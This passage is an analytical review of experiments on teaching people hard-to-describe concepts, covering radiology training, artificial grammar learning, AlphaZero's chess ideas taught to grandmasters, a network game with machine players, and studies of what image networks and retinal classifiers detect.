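d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of abnormal images that a person calls abnormal, the false-alarm rate is the share of normal images that she calls abnormal, and z converts each share into standard deviations on a bell curve. Guessing gives a d′ of 0. The average d′ was 0.27 before training, 0.38 after it and 0.26 at the final test. For someone who favours neither answer, these averages correspond to about 55%, 57% and 55% correct. The differences between the three tests weren't statistically significant (p = .077).

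Raat and colleagues then split the group into nine people they called learners, whose d′ tended to rise over the nine sessions, and six others, whose d′ tended to fall. The learners made a significant gain of 0.21 between the first two tests but had lost most of it by the third. To check that the split hadn't created this gain, the team simulated people answering at random and found no gain among the simulated "learners".

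The simulation doesn't rule out day-to-day changes in alertness as an explanation, because it doesn't model them. Participants took the first test in the same sitting as their first training session, and the second test in the same sitting as their last. Someone who was simply more alert on the last day than on the first would tend to count as a learner, do better on the second test, and lose the advantage a week later.

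Raat and colleagues argue that people would have remembered a deliberate strategy, so the forgetting means the training must have tuned their perception instead. But people who had learned very little would show the same decline. The best evidence for real learning is the learners' final d′ of 0.57 on the images without visible lesions, close to the 0.59 that radiologists scored in an earlier study of opposite-breast images. Even on these images, the learners were above chance before training.

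*Deep learning can be used to train naïve, nonprofessional observers* (Hegdé, 2020) reported much larger gains on an easier task. ("Deep learning" here means people learning from many labelled examples.) Every mammogram contained one conspicuous region, which was cancerous in half of them and benign in the rest. People could look as long as they liked, and they heard a sound when they were right. They trained in blocks of 48 images until they reached a d′ of 1.35 (about 75% correct) three blocks in a row.

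All 14 people who finished the main experiment reached the criterion, after 12 to 39 blocks, and then did well on images they hadn't trained on. However, training ended only when a person reached the criterion, so everyone who finished had to have succeeded. Three others dropped out before reaching it, and they might or might not have learned eventually.

Two smaller experiments suggest that showing people where to look made the task much easier, as it did with the chicks. When 11 people could look at each image again with the suspicious region outlined, the median number of blocks fell from about 22 to 13. Four more people also received the radiologists' diagnostic notes, with the technical terms explained. Their median was 10.5, but four people are too few to show that the notes helped.

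Chen, HolcDorf and colleagues, in *Perceptual training to improve hip fracture identification in conventional radiographs*, trained about 140 novices on hip X-rays. Depending on the experiment, people saw between 200 and 1,280 images, in one session or over two days. After a mistake, the image came back with arrows pointing to any fracture, so people received more than right-or-wrong feedback. In the two experiments with a test before training, people scored 55.9% on that test.

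The average novice never caught up with radiologists in their first two years of training, but the best novices did much better. Chen and colleagues picked the top five novices in each experiment by their scores on the first half of the final test, then scored them on the second half so that lucky guesses wouldn't inflate the result. They estimate that such people need about 1,120 images, or 52 minutes, to match fully qualified radiologists. They also excluded nine people who stayed at or below chance throughout, because they thought these people weren't engaging with the task. They may be right, but a study of how many people can't learn a concept would have to count them.

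None of the three papers describes asking people what they had learned to look for. Hegdé's study comes closest, in that three people clicked where they thought the cancer was. After training their clicks landed nearer to it, so they could at least report a location, much as Carlson could.

The studies therefore show that some people can pass the example test without a description, but they don't rule out that a description would work. Partial descriptions already exist for the concepts that people learned best. Hegdé writes that the calcium deposits in his images look speckled and the masses look clumped. The most plausible tacit concept in these studies is the abnormality that radiologists sense in images without a lesion, but it also has the weakest evidence of learning.

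### What counts as being unable to say

Interviews with the trainees would have helped, but psychologists have disagreed for decades about what to conclude when people can't report what they know. The dispute began with Arthur Reber's 1967 experiments on artificial grammars. The review chapter *Implicit learning* explains that people in these experiments first study strings of letters that follow hidden rules, usually without being told that there are rules. They then judge whether new strings follow the same rules.

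In a toy grammar, for example, every string might start with T, continue with zero or more Ps and then an X, and end in S or V. TXS, TPXV and TPPXS are grammatical, but TSX is not. *Implicit learning 50 years on* (Reber, Batterink and colleagues) reports that people in Reber's experiments became sensitive to the structure of the strings, seemingly without any awareness of underlying rules. Reber concluded that they had absorbed the grammar unconsciously.

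But people can do well on such a test without knowing the grammar. Someone who has noticed only which pairs of letters occur together will reject TSX, because she has never seen TS or SX. She will wrongly accept PPXS, in which every pair is familiar but the first letter is wrong.

In *Synthetic grammar learning* (1990), Perruchet and Pacteau tested this explanation in three experiments. In the first, people who had studied only a list of letter pairs judged new strings no differently from people who had studied whole strings. In the second, people were extremely poor at rejecting strings like PPXS, although still better than chance. In the third, the pairs people could consciously recognize were enough to account for their judgements. So people who couldn't state the grammar could report much of what they were using when asked about letter pairs.

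Dulany, Carlson and Dewey, in *A case of syntactical learning and judgment*, examined whether people make up their own conscious rules that partly overlap with the official grammar. Dienes, Broadbent and Berry (1991), in *Implicit and Explicit Knowledge Bases in Artificial Grammar Learning*, showed that the rules people gave when asked to describe their knowledge freely weren't enough to explain how well they classified strings, but their judgements about isolated parts of strings were.

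Shanks and St. John (1994), in *Characteristics of dissociable human learning systems*, set two conditions that a study must meet to claim that people are unaware of what they have learned. Under the *information criterion*, the question must cover the information that people used. Asking about the grammar fails this criterion if people used letter pairs. Under the *sensitivity criterion*, the question must detect knowledge as well as the performance measure does. Free description often fails this criterion because people leave out hunches and fragments that still influence their choices.

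### Applying the criteria to descriptions

Both conditions apply to the description test. Suppose someone who has learned the toy grammar writes, "TP and XS are fine, TS is wrong." An examiner looking for the grammar would mark this as a failure, although it may accurately describe what she knows. The same could happen with the information-integration category that people may have sorted by the number of dots.

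To meet the information criterion, the experimenter should compare the reader's judgements with the learner's as well as the model's. Suppose a learner agrees with the model on 80% of cases, and a reader of her note agrees with her on every case. The reader disagrees with the model on 20% of cases only because the learner does, so the note has conveyed her judgements perfectly. Biederman and Shiffrar made roughly this comparison when they correlated novices' results with professionals' picture by picture.

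Sensitivity is a harder problem when people have learned only a little. Suppose a learner gets 58% right, where guessing would get 50%, and her note conveys half of that advantage, so that a reader gets 54%. An experimenter would need about 1,200 judgements to have an 80% chance of telling the reader from a guesser at the 5% significance level. With 50 judgements, the note would probably look useless. Raat and colleagues' participants performed at about this level, so even a good description of what they had learned could easily have failed a small test.

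Experimenters can also make it easier for people to report what they know. They can ask a learner to circle the part of an image that matters, to choose among candidate descriptions, or to judge fragments as Dienes and colleagues' participants did. Somebody else can then turn the answers into a description, so the learner doesn't have to write it, just as Carlson never produced the sentence about convex beads.

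The description test is therefore asymmetric. A concept isn't tacit if readers can apply a short description to held-out cases about as well as trained people can, but failure rules out only that description. American schools began training chick sexers in 1934, so by 1987 the skill had seemed to require long practice for about half a century.

Repeated failures to describe a concept are stronger evidence that it is tacit than a single failure, if the writers try different approaches. Biederman's colleagues all studied the same textbook figure without knowing which part of it mattered, so their failures added little evidence to his own. A claim that a concept is tacit is more convincing if the writers had access to trained people, knew which parts of the image those people relied on, and could revise their descriptions after seeing where readers went wrong.

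## Teaching people strategies found by game-playing systems

Schut and colleagues extracted strategic ideas from AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, and tried to teach them to grandmasters. The right answers came from the program, rather than from human experts or medical diagnoses as in the studies of chicks and X-rays.

### Extracting concepts from AlphaZero

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search procedure. Given a position, the network outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of the result. The search uses these numbers to explore possible continuations, and AlphaZero plays the first move of the continuation the search rates best.

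In the preprint *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for ideas that AlphaZero had acquired late in its training. They simulated 1,308 games and kept 3,974 positions in which the finished program preferred a different move from a version 75 Elo points weaker. In such positions, they compared the line AlphaZero chose with clearly worse lines from the same search.

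Call the network's activations after t moves z⁺ₜ in the chosen line and z⁻ₜ in a worse one. A concept is a list of weights v, one for each activation, that solves this problem:

minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every t up to T

The product v · z is a weighted sum of the activations, and it measures how strongly the concept is present. The constraint therefore requires the concept to be at least as strong at every step of the chosen line as in the worse line. (For plans that avoid something, the inequality is reversed.) ‖v‖₁ is the total size of the weights, and keeping it small pushes most of them to zero. In a toy network with three activations, suppose that these are (5, 2, 1) after one move of the chosen line and (3, 2, 4) after one move of the worse line. The weights (1, 0, 0) satisfy the constraint, because 5 is more than 3. (So would a list of zeros, which is also the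 smallest possible answer, so the team's software presumably demands some minimum difference as well.)

The method works fairly well on concepts that people already have. The inequality held in about 92% of test cases for themes from a standard set of strategic puzzles, and in about 76% for concepts taken from the chess engine Stockfish. Random weights would satisfy it in about half. But it's easy to find weights that fit a single position, since one of the layers the team used has 16,384 activations. Many candidates were familiar ideas or applied to only one position, so the team added two filters.

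The first filter checks whether another AI can learn the concept. The team collected *prototypes*, positions in which the concept's weights give a higher score to AlphaZero's line than to a worse one. The pupil was an earlier version of AlphaZero that picked the same move as the finished program in fewer than 20% of these positions. The team trained it to match the finished program's move probabilities on some prototypes, then tested it on others. Pupils trained on a concept's prototypes improved more than pupils trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

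The second filter looks for concepts that are more typical of AlphaZero's games than of grandmasters' games. From each set of games, the team calculated the main directions in which the network's activations vary. They then tried to rebuild v from k of these directions:

novelty = (error using directions from human games) − (error using directions from AlphaZero's games)

For instance, errors of 0.30 and 0.20 would give a novelty score of 0.10. A concept passed only if its score was positive for every k tested, and 27.1% of the candidates left after the first filter failed. Fewer than 2 in 100 of the original candidates passed both filters.

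The novelty filter is a weaker test of novelty than its name suggests. The candidates came from AlphaZero's games, so directions from those games had an advantage. Grandmasters may also understand an idea that rarely comes up in their games.

### Four grandmasters

Schut and colleagues then taught 13 of the surviving concepts to four grandmasters, three or four each. In the first phase, the grandmasters suggested moves for four puzzles per concept. In the second, they studied AlphaZero's lines for the same puzzles. In the third, they solved new puzzles for the same concepts. The team asked them to spend two hours on the first phase, one on the second and two on the third, working at home.

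This is a difficult version of the example test because nobody told the grandmasters which puzzles belonged to the same concept. A player with 12 solutions had to work this out herself, and she had only an hour to study them, or about five minutes per puzzle.

| Grandmaster | Before teaching | After teaching | Percentages in the preprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0/12 | 5/12 | 0% → 42% |
| 2 | 4/12 | 7/12 | 33% → 58% |
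| 3 | 3/12 | 5/12 | 25% → 42% |
| 4 | 6/16 | 7/15 | 38% → 44% |

The raw scores come from the journal version and match the preprint except for the fourth grandmaster. The journal gives this player's score as 7/15, which is 47%, but the preprint's 44% corresponds to 7/16. The improvement of 6 percentage points reported in the journal also fits 7/16. The 7/15 may be a misprint, and it makes little difference.

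In total, the grandmasters found AlphaZero's move in 13 of 52 puzzles (25%) before teaching and 24 of 51 (47%) after it. They closed about 29% of the gap between their starting score and full agreement with AlphaZero.

### Did they learn the concepts?

The team randomly assigned different puzzles to the phases before and after teaching. The later puzzles may still have been easier, but the random assignment makes it possible to calculate how often chance alone would produce a given improvement.

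One grandmaster went from 0/4 to 2/4 on a concept that Schut and colleagues cite as evidence that people can learn such ideas. Suppose that teaching had no effect, and that this player could solve two of the eight puzzles whichever phase they appeared in. Those two puzzles could be placed in 28 equally likely ways, 6 of which put both in the final phase, so chance would produce this improvement 21% of the time. With four puzzles per phase, only a jump from 0/4 to 4/4 would be convincing on its own, because chance would produce it 1 time in 70. The next-best results, such as 0/4 to 3/4, would happen by chance 1 time in 14.

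The evidence is stronger for the group as a whole. A two-sided exact test on all the puzzles gives p = .024. Much of this evidence comes from the first grandmaster, though, and p rises to .17 without that player.

Schut and colleagues analysed the 13 concepts. Performance improved on eight, stayed level on three and fell on two. The average improvement was 0.85 puzzles, with a reported standard error of 0.12, which looks too small. Eight gains, three zeros and two losses that average 0.85 must vary enough to give a standard error of at least about 0.32. At 0.32, the improvement would still be significant (p is about .02), but by a much narrower margin than with the published figure.

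The grandmasters probably got better at finding AlphaZero's moves, but it's less clear that they learned the particular concepts. The study had no control group, and the team acknowledges that the lessons may have primed players to look for complex and counterintuitive moves in general. This habit would have helped with the puzzles, because the team chose positions where a slightly weaker AlphaZero preferred another move. A grandmaster who learned only to distrust the natural move might have improved just as much.

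Schut and colleagues reply that top players search for non-obvious ideas anyway, so priming should affect them less. That is plausible, but the team's own experiment with AI pupils gives a reason for doubt. Pupils trained on one concept's prototypes also improved on random positions, so they had learned something more general as well. The grandmasters' final test could not measure this kind of improvement because it contained only puzzles from the concepts they had studied.

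A better design would teach concept A to half the players and concept B to the other half, then test everyone on both. Better habits would raise both scores, while learning a concept would mainly raise the score for that concept. Varying the explanations would also help. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, a 2025 chess-teaching study, showed learners recommended moves with no explanation, a placebo explanation or a useful one. It taught the standard tactics of forks and pins, but the same comparison would work for AlphaZero's ideas.

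### When agreement with AlphaZero is the wrong measure

A grandmaster can also understand AlphaZero's idea and still be marked wrong. In one endgame, AlphaZero played a pawn move that forces a draw. The grandmaster who saw this move understood it completely but called it "practically definitely a wrong move", because other moves also draw but give a human opponent chances to go wrong. AlphaZero's training did not favor one drawing move over another. According to the preprint, several moves were equally viable in another drawn position.

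Schut and colleagues counted an answer as wrong if the move was right but the reasoning was incorrect. This sensibly excludes lucky guesses, but it makes the score depend partly on how well players explained themselves. In the final phase, grandmasters also often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments but chose a different one, and these answers counted as wrong too. The team suspects that the grandmasters fell back on familiar strategies.

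All the puzzles came from standard chess, as *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) points out. That paper examines another network, which plays at 2750 Elo in standard chess but closer to amateur level in Chess960, where the pieces start in a shuffled order. AlphaZero may be different, but a network's chess knowledge can depend heavily on familiar kinds of position, and new puzzles from standard chess wouldn't reveal this.

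### Are the chess concepts tacit?

Schut and colleagues found the concepts hard to label without oversimplifying, but they summarize one as roughly "dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board". In its main example, most players would continue attacking the enemy king, but AlphaZero moves its queen away to regroup on the other side of the board. They describe the concept behind the improvement from 0/4 to 2/4 at more length, as exploiting the opponent's weaknesses for strategic and preventive purposes while improving the placement of one's own pieces.

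These descriptions would fit many good chess moves, so they probably wouldn't help a reader find the right one, but nobody tested this. The team wrote them to give readers of the paper an impression of the concepts, and the grandmasters learned from AlphaZero's lines alone. The remark about oversimplifying is therefore evidence that one team had difficulty describing the concepts, not that descriptions failed a test.

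The team also tried to explain the concepts by linking them statistically to familiar ones. The concept that went from 0/4 to 2/4 was linked to "space" (control of territory) and "recapture". However, the full network contains 29% of all possible links, so a link to a familiar concept isn't very informative.

One grandmaster seemed not to learn a concept that Schut and colleagues describe as playing for space despite having less material. This case is the best clue to what a short description might leave out. In the first phase, the grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a position where White was a pawn down. After seeing the full line, the grandmaster explained the plan well, saying that Black had no active moves, so White could take its time. In the final phase, the solution to another puzzle for the same concept was a slow pawn advance on the other side of the board. The grandmaster rejected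 it because Black could try to hold on to the extra material. In AlphaZero's line, Black can do so, but the black rook defending the material counts as badly placed.

Schut and colleagues conclude that the grandmaster didn't learn the concept, and suggest that learning it may take more examples. One missed puzzle is weak evidence of failure, as two solved puzzles were of success. But the case shows how someone could state an idea correctly and still be unable to apply it. Every grandmaster knows that space can make up for a missing pawn, but it's hard to judge how much space is enough. The rule "play for space when it's worth more than the material" helps about as little with that judgment as "it belongs to B if it's larger than it is dense" did with the rectangles. If AlphaZero's concepts have a tacit part, it may be this sort of weighing.

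Readable rules can miss what makes chess play strong. *Towards the Automatic Synthesis of Interpretable Chess Tactics* (2026) compares automatically generated tactics with the moves that engines prefer. Most of the tactics were closer than a random baseline to a weak engine's preferences, but all of them were further than the baseline from the preferences of Stockfish 14, a very strong engine. This doesn't rule out good readable rules, since another method might produce them.

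Language models could make a proper description test easier to run. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) notes that models can now explain their reasoning in English, and suggests that this might help people learn from superhuman systems. Experimenters could test this by giving one group of players only a written explanation of a concept and another group only AlphaZero's lines, then comparing the groups on new puzzles. They would also need to account for explanations that sound convincing but have little to do with why the model chose the move.

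### A strategy that people rarely find but can learn

In *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries*, Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2025) studied people learning from a machine, with 1,155 participants and a proper control group. They designed the task themselves, so they knew the best strategy and could state it in a sentence.

Players made ten moves through a network of 12 nodes connected by links. Each link was worth between −50 and +400 points, and players saw only the links leading out of nodes they had visited. They could reach the links worth 400 only by accepting at least three losses. A player who avoids losses can score at most 10 × 200 = 2,000 points, while one who takes three losses first can score 3 × (−50) + 7 × 400 = 2,650.

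Each population consisted of five generations of eight players. In 15 populations everyone was human, and in the other 15, three of the eight players in the first generation were small neural networks, which had found the better strategy within about five minutes of training. From the second generation on, people saw the average scores of five players from the previous generation and chose one to learn from. They knew that some players might be machines but not which ones. On each of four of the game's networks, they watched that player's solution, copied it, and then tried the network alone. Finally, they solved four new networks, and the next generation could learn from these solutions.

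Of the 600 people in the human-only populations, one discovered the better strategy, and four others learned it from that person. In the mixed populations, 90% of the people in the second generation chose to learn from a machine. Nine of the 15 mixed populations kept the strategy until the last generation, and the other six lost it.

Brinkmann and colleagues counted a generation as having the strategy if its best player averaged more than 2,000 points, so a population could be said to have kept the strategy even if only one person in eight used it. Average scores give a better idea of how widely people learned it. In the second generation, the estimated average from the statistical model was 1,887 points in the mixed populations and 1,482 in the human-only populations. By the last generation, the estimates were 1,815 and 1,586. The mixed populations were still ahead, but their average was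 never high enough to suggest that everyone was using the strategy.

Brinkmann and colleagues also measured agreement by checking whether each move was the one the machine would have made. Their coefficients imply that a typical person in the second generation agreed with the machine on about 80% of moves in the mixed populations and 56% in the human-only ones. The 56% serves as a baseline because almost nobody in the human-only populations knew the strategy. People who could learn from machines closed about 55% of the gap between that baseline and full agreement. In the last generation, which was four steps removed from the machines, people closed about 36% of it.

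The participants had to use the strategy on networks they hadn't seen before, so they learned something general. The control group also rules out practice alone as the explanation. The experiment therefore passes the example test much more clearly than the chess study does, though for a far simpler concept.

### Discovery difficulty and transmission difficulty

Brinkmann and colleagues distinguish how hard a strategy is to find (*discovery difficulty*) from how hard it is to learn from someone who already has it (*transmission difficulty*). None of the 195 people in the first generations of their experiment discovered the strategy, although each played ten networks, but people could learn it by watching somebody use it. If the experimenters had offered only trial and error, they would have seen nearly everybody fail and might have called the strategy inaccessible.

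The odd-number rule in the category-learning experiments was also hard to find but easy to pass on. Whether a concept is unnamed, tacit or inaccessible depends on what happens after someone shows it to people or tells them about it.

To explore other combinations of the two difficulties, Brinkmann and colleagues simulated populations structured like those in the experiment. Each agent used a random, a short-sighted or an optimal strategy, worth 600, 1,400 or 2,200 points on average. When trying something new, a human agent found the optimal strategy with probability d, and a machine agent was 1,000 times more likely to find it. Agents copied the strategy of a player from the previous generation with probability t, which ranged from 0.7 to 1.

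Suppose d is 1 in 10,000. Agents explore on half of their six initial tasks, so the chance that any of eight human agents finds the optimal strategy in the first generation is about 0.2%. With three machine agents, it is about 60%. If d is much higher, humans find the strategy without help, and if d is much lower, the machines usually miss it too. The machines made a lasting difference only when d was between these extremes and copying was reliable enough for the strategy to survive.

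The benefit of having machines almost disappeared when the agents learned from a random player instead of the best of five. A teaching experiment can therefore fail because learners can't tell which examples are good, even if they could learn the concept from good ones. The people in the real experiment had scores to guide them.

The simulation shows what follows from these assumptions, but not how many real machine strategies fall into the favourable range. The experiment can't show that either, because Brinkmann and colleagues adjusted the task over ten rounds of pilot studies until people could learn the strategy but not find it on their own. In one early pilot, people failed to repeat the strategy even after seeing it. After the team simplified the task and redesigned the networks, most people learned it, but some also began to find it unaided, so the team made it harder to find again.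 The pilots were small, often with ten people each, but they suggest that modest changes to the lessons or the task can determine whether people pass an example test.

### What people wrote about the strategy

Brinkmann and colleagues asked every participant to describe their strategy in writing before and after learning from another player. Three trained coders, who didn't know which group the descriptions came from, checked whether each description mentioned deliberately accepting losses. In generations two to five of the mixed populations, 2.7% of people mentioned this before learning from another player and 39.8% did afterwards. In the human-only populations, the figures were 1.7% and 1.9%. One participant advised others to "take a loss for the first three moves" and then go back and forth between two high-scoring points.

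Most people in the mixed populations didn't write down the strategy, even though it was simple. Many may have used it without being able to describe it, which would make it look tacit. But they may also never have learned it, or not bothered to write it down because they knew the next generation wouldn't see their text.

The paper doesn't show which explanation is right. It displays each person's score and the coding of each person's text in separate diagrams, but reports no analysis that connects them. The averages allow a rough check. Across generations two to five, the model's estimates are about 1,843 points for the mixed populations and 1,534 for the human-only ones. If people who had learned the strategy scored 2,200, as in the simulation, and everyone else scored 1,534, then about 46% of people in the mixed populations must have learned it. If the learners scored the maximum of 2,650,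 the figure would be 28%.

The share of people who wrote the strategy down, 39.8%, falls within this range, so nearly everyone who learned it may also have been able to describe it. The calculation is crude because some people may have used the strategy only part of the time. The data are public, so somebody could settle the question by counting the high scorers who left the strategy out of their text and the low scorers who included it.

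If high scorers left the strategy out of their written reports, that would show that a report can miss knowledge that one sentence could express. This is the sensitivity problem that Shanks and St. John identified. Low scorers who described the strategy would show that people can state a strategy without being able to carry it out.

The pilots provide some evidence of that second kind. In one, participants received the strategy in writing, but only 4 out of 10 could reproduce it, either in their play or in words. Two rounds later, making the written instructions more prominent did not significantly improve the results. In a later version of the task, 3 out of 10 people understood the strategy but struggled to execute it. An experimenter who scored only their play might have concluded that the description was inadequate and the strategy tacit.

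Similarly, some grandmasters mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments but played another one. A description test could separate understanding from execution by giving readers two tasks. They could first identify which of two finished solutions follows the description, then produce a solution of their own. Readers who pass the first task but fail the second have understood the description, even if they need practice to use it.

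*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) makes a broader case for experiments on learning. For concepts taken from AI models, the most useful next experiment may combine the two studies above. It would teach AlphaZero's ideas, use a control group and written reports as in the network game, and link each player's text to that player's score.

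## Teaching people what image networks detect

Each AlphaZero concept was a list of weights over thousands of activations, and the grandmasters spent hours on three or four of these concepts. Image networks allow a much simpler experiment. A single *unit* (in these studies, usually one channel of a layer, averaged over the picture) assigns every picture a number, the unit's activation. That number is a model concept, and an experimenter can compute it for any picture.

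### Choosing the picture that activates a unit

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested people on units from GoogLeNet, a network that classifies photographs. For each unit, a participant saw nine reference pictures that activated it very strongly and nine that activated it very weakly. Alongside these were two new photographs, one from each extreme. The participant clicked the one she thought activated the unit strongly, then found out whether she was right.

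The reference pictures were either ordinary photographs or synthetic images, which a program makes by starting from noise and changing the pixels step by step to raise the unit's activation. The ten participants chose correctly 92% of the time with photographs and 82% with synthetic images. Without reference pictures, they were close to the 50% expected from guessing. The network's answer is correct by construction, so the recovered shares are 0.84 for photographs and 0.64 for synthetic images. Photographs helped more even though researchers often assume that synthetic images are more informative, since a photograph of a dog contains much besides what the unit responds to.

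Nobody has to name the concept in this kind of example test. The participant only has to see which photograph goes with the reference pictures, and the experimenter doesn't have to know what the pictures have in common. Borowski and colleagues admit that they were often surprised when people chose correctly and didn't know how they had done it. The units that people found difficult tended to have very varied reference pictures, or features that matched no human concept. In a second experiment with 23 people, those who worked with neural networks did no better than those who didn't.

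Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested whether people knew more precisely what activates a unit. They took a photograph that activated a unit strongly and made two copies, each partly covered by a square. They placed one square where it reduced the activation most and the other where it reduced it least. People had to pick the copy that still activated the unit strongly. Without reference pictures, they got 60% right, possibly by assuming that the main object in the photograph mattered. With references of any kind, they got between 66% and 68%. An increase from 60% to 67% closes only about 18% of the gap to a perfect score. People who can tell that a unit responds to pictures of dogs may still not know whether it responds to the eye or the whole face.

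### How much people need to understand

The two photographs in Borowski and colleagues' task came from opposite extremes of a unit's responses, so a participant could choose correctly with only a rough idea of the concept. Suppose a unit responds to stripes on animals, and the pictures that activate it most are all zebras while those that activate it least are all office buildings. A participant who thinks the unit responds to animals will choose correctly every time. She would make mistakes only if both pictures showed animals, such as a zebra and a horse.

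Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, found that people's success depended heavily on these extremes. They tested 767 units from nine networks, including some much larger and more accurate than GoogLeNet. With photographs as references, people scored about 80% on average, and no network was easier to understand than GoogLeNet. They then repeated the test on two of the networks using less extreme photographs, starting at the 99th percentile of each unit's activations. Accuracy dropped sharply with photographs as references and fell almost to chance with synthetic images.

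Pictures at the 99th percentile are still far from typical, since only 10,000 in a collection of a million photographs activate the unit more strongly. Understanding a model concept means being able to predict its value for any input, and most inputs are much less extreme. The 80% is therefore a poor estimate of how much of the concept people recovered.

People can also choose correctly by elimination. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) reproduces a trial from the 2023 task in which the weakly activating reference pictures make it obvious that the unit isn't a corn detector. That is enough to solve the trial, although it's hard to say what the strongly activating pictures have in common. Three of Borowski and colleagues' participants also stressed that the weakly activating pictures were important to their decisions.

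To measure this effect, the 2026 paper describes a control experiment that replaces the strongly activating references with pictures containing little or no information about the feature. If the task measures only understanding of the feature, people's accuracy should drop to 50%, and anything above that comes from some other strategy. Borowski and colleagues' condition without references can't detect elimination because it also removed the weakly activating pictures.

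*Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with MAgnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023) introduced a new way of making the synthetic images and tested it on 191 people with a version of the covered-square task. According to *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), people predicted activations better with the new images than with the older kind. They also had more trouble predicting a vision transformer, a newer type of network, than two older networks. However, the units came from the output layer, where each unit stands for a category the network learned to recognize. Most of these concepts already have names, so the experiment is less informative about unnamed ones.

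### Why these experiments have no learning curves

Sessions in these experiments are short, and the reference pictures stay on the screen while people choose, so nobody has to remember a concept or build one up over many trials. In the 2023 study, each participant did 40 main trials, each with a different unit. Zimmermann and colleagues also barred people from taking part again, to avoid learning effects. That makes sense for comparing networks, but it gave nobody a chance to improve on any particular unit. If scores rose during a session, the improvement would show that people were getting used to the task.

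(Some people took part again anyway. The published dataset includes 10,570 responses that the team excluded only for this reason. These could show whether practice helps with the task in general.)

A training-rate test would use one unit throughout, show the references for only the first few trials, and give people feedback on a few hundred photographs from the unit's whole range of activations. Zimmermann and colleagues estimate that 200,000 responses would cost about $25,000. At that price, 200 trials with each of 30 people would cost about $750 per unit.

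The resulting curve would also depend on which examples people saw. In *L-WISE*, Talbot, Kreiman and colleagues (2024) taught people image categories, using a neural network to estimate how hard each training image was to recognize and to alter images so that the features of their category stood out. On ordinary held-out images, people who learned this way were 33–72% more accurate than a control group. The categories had human labels, but experimenters could choose and alter examples of a unit's concept in a similar way. People who learn a concept slowly from randomly chosen examples might just need better examples.

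### Telling a patient's sex from the retina

Researchers have gone beyond matching pictures for one concept, the difference between men's and women's retinas, and tried to teach it to people directly. Eye doctors had examined retinas for over 150 years without noticing a way to tell the two apart. In 2018, Poplin and colleagues reported a network that could identify a person's sex from retinal photographs with an AUC of 0.97. *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* (Korot, Pontikos and colleagues, 2021) reported an AUC of 0.93 using software that requires no programming. That network correctly classified 86.5% of photographs from the study that supplied its training data and 78.6% of photographs from an eye hospital.

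Ophthalmologists proposed many explanations for how networks identify sex from fundus photographs, including traces of mascara. Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020), in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans*, investigated using their own network, which identified sex correctly 82.9% of the time. One explanation was that the network detected a pattern that arises because most women have two X chromosomes, one of which is inactive in each cell. To test this, the team gave it 36 photographs from people with Turner syndrome, who have only one X chromosome. It classified 33 of the photographs as female, so it probably doesn't use this pattern.

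The team then covered small parts of photographs with grey squares and recorded how the network's output changed. In 80% of 120 photographs, the output depended heavily on the area around the optic disc, the pale spot where the optic nerve and blood vessels enter the eye. After looking at hundreds of photographs that the network had classified correctly, the team noticed that the angles between blood vessels differed between the sexes. They chose the angle that people could judge most easily, between the upper and lower veins on the side of the disc nearer the nose. A narrow angle suggests a woman and a wide one a man.

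They put the rule into an online quiz. People read a tutorial, practised on 50 photographs with feedback, and then judged 50 more without it. The 210 people who completed the quiz averaged 54%, and ophthalmologists did no better than anyone else. (Dieck and colleagues count 30 ophthalmologists and 190 others, which adds up to 220, not 210.) The recovered share is (54 − 50) / (82.9 − 50), or about 0.12.

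The top performers scored around 70%, for a recovered share of about 0.61. It is tempting to conclude that some people have a talent for this, but luck is enough to explain these scores. Someone who guesses on 50 photographs has a 0.33% chance of getting at least 35 right. The chance that at least one of 210 guessers does so is

1 − (1 − 0.0033)²¹⁰ ≈ 0.50

If 210 people all guessed, the best would typically score 68% or 70%. If they all had a true accuracy of 54% instead, about three would score 70% or more by luck. To find out whether the top performers really were better, the team would have to test them again on new photographs, much as Chen and colleagues did with their best novices on hip X-rays. Dieck and colleagues report improvement among people who took the quiz several times, but these people chose to come back, and those who did badly may have been more likely to give up.

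The low average score may be due to the rule itself. Some photographs that everyone classified correctly had an obviously narrow or wide angle. Among the women's eyes that everyone got wrong, the team repeatedly noticed a different pattern, with a nearly horizontal upper vein and a steep lower one. This suggests that people were following the rule and that it led them to the wrong answer. Dieck and colleagues don't report how accurate the rule would be if someone measured the angle exactly. If it were 56% accurate, people who scored 54% would have achieved two-thirds of the possible improvement over chance (50%).

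People who took the quiz were also given the rule and the examples together, so the 54% could come from the tutorial, the 50 practice photographs or both.

### Markers from a network's visualizations

Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023) had much more success in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*. They trained a network on fewer than 5,000 photographs and used two kinds of visualization to see what it responded to. One highlighted the regions that mattered most to its output, and the other altered a photograph to make that output more male or more female. The "male" versions gained thick structures that looked like blood vessels, and their optic discs had sharper edges.

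The team turned their impressions of these pictures into 14 measurable hypotheses, such as "men's vessels have more branches", and tested them on 100 new photographs. Nine passed, and five of those passed again on another 400 photographs. The vessel network in men's eyes had more branches, more branching points and a greater total length. Vessels also covered more of one quarter of the retina, and the ring around the optic disc was darker.

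The second check showed that the first had exaggerated the differences. The number of branches differed by 1.07 standard deviations in the first set of photographs but by only 0.27 in the second, where none of the five differences exceeded 0.3.

The team then taught these differences to 26 ophthalmologists and 31 people without medical expertise. The training took about 15 minutes and consisted of a short illustrated presentation and practice on 50 pairs of photographs with feedback. Each pair showed a man's retina and a woman's, and participants had to pick the man's. They judged 100 pairs without feedback before the training and 100 after it.

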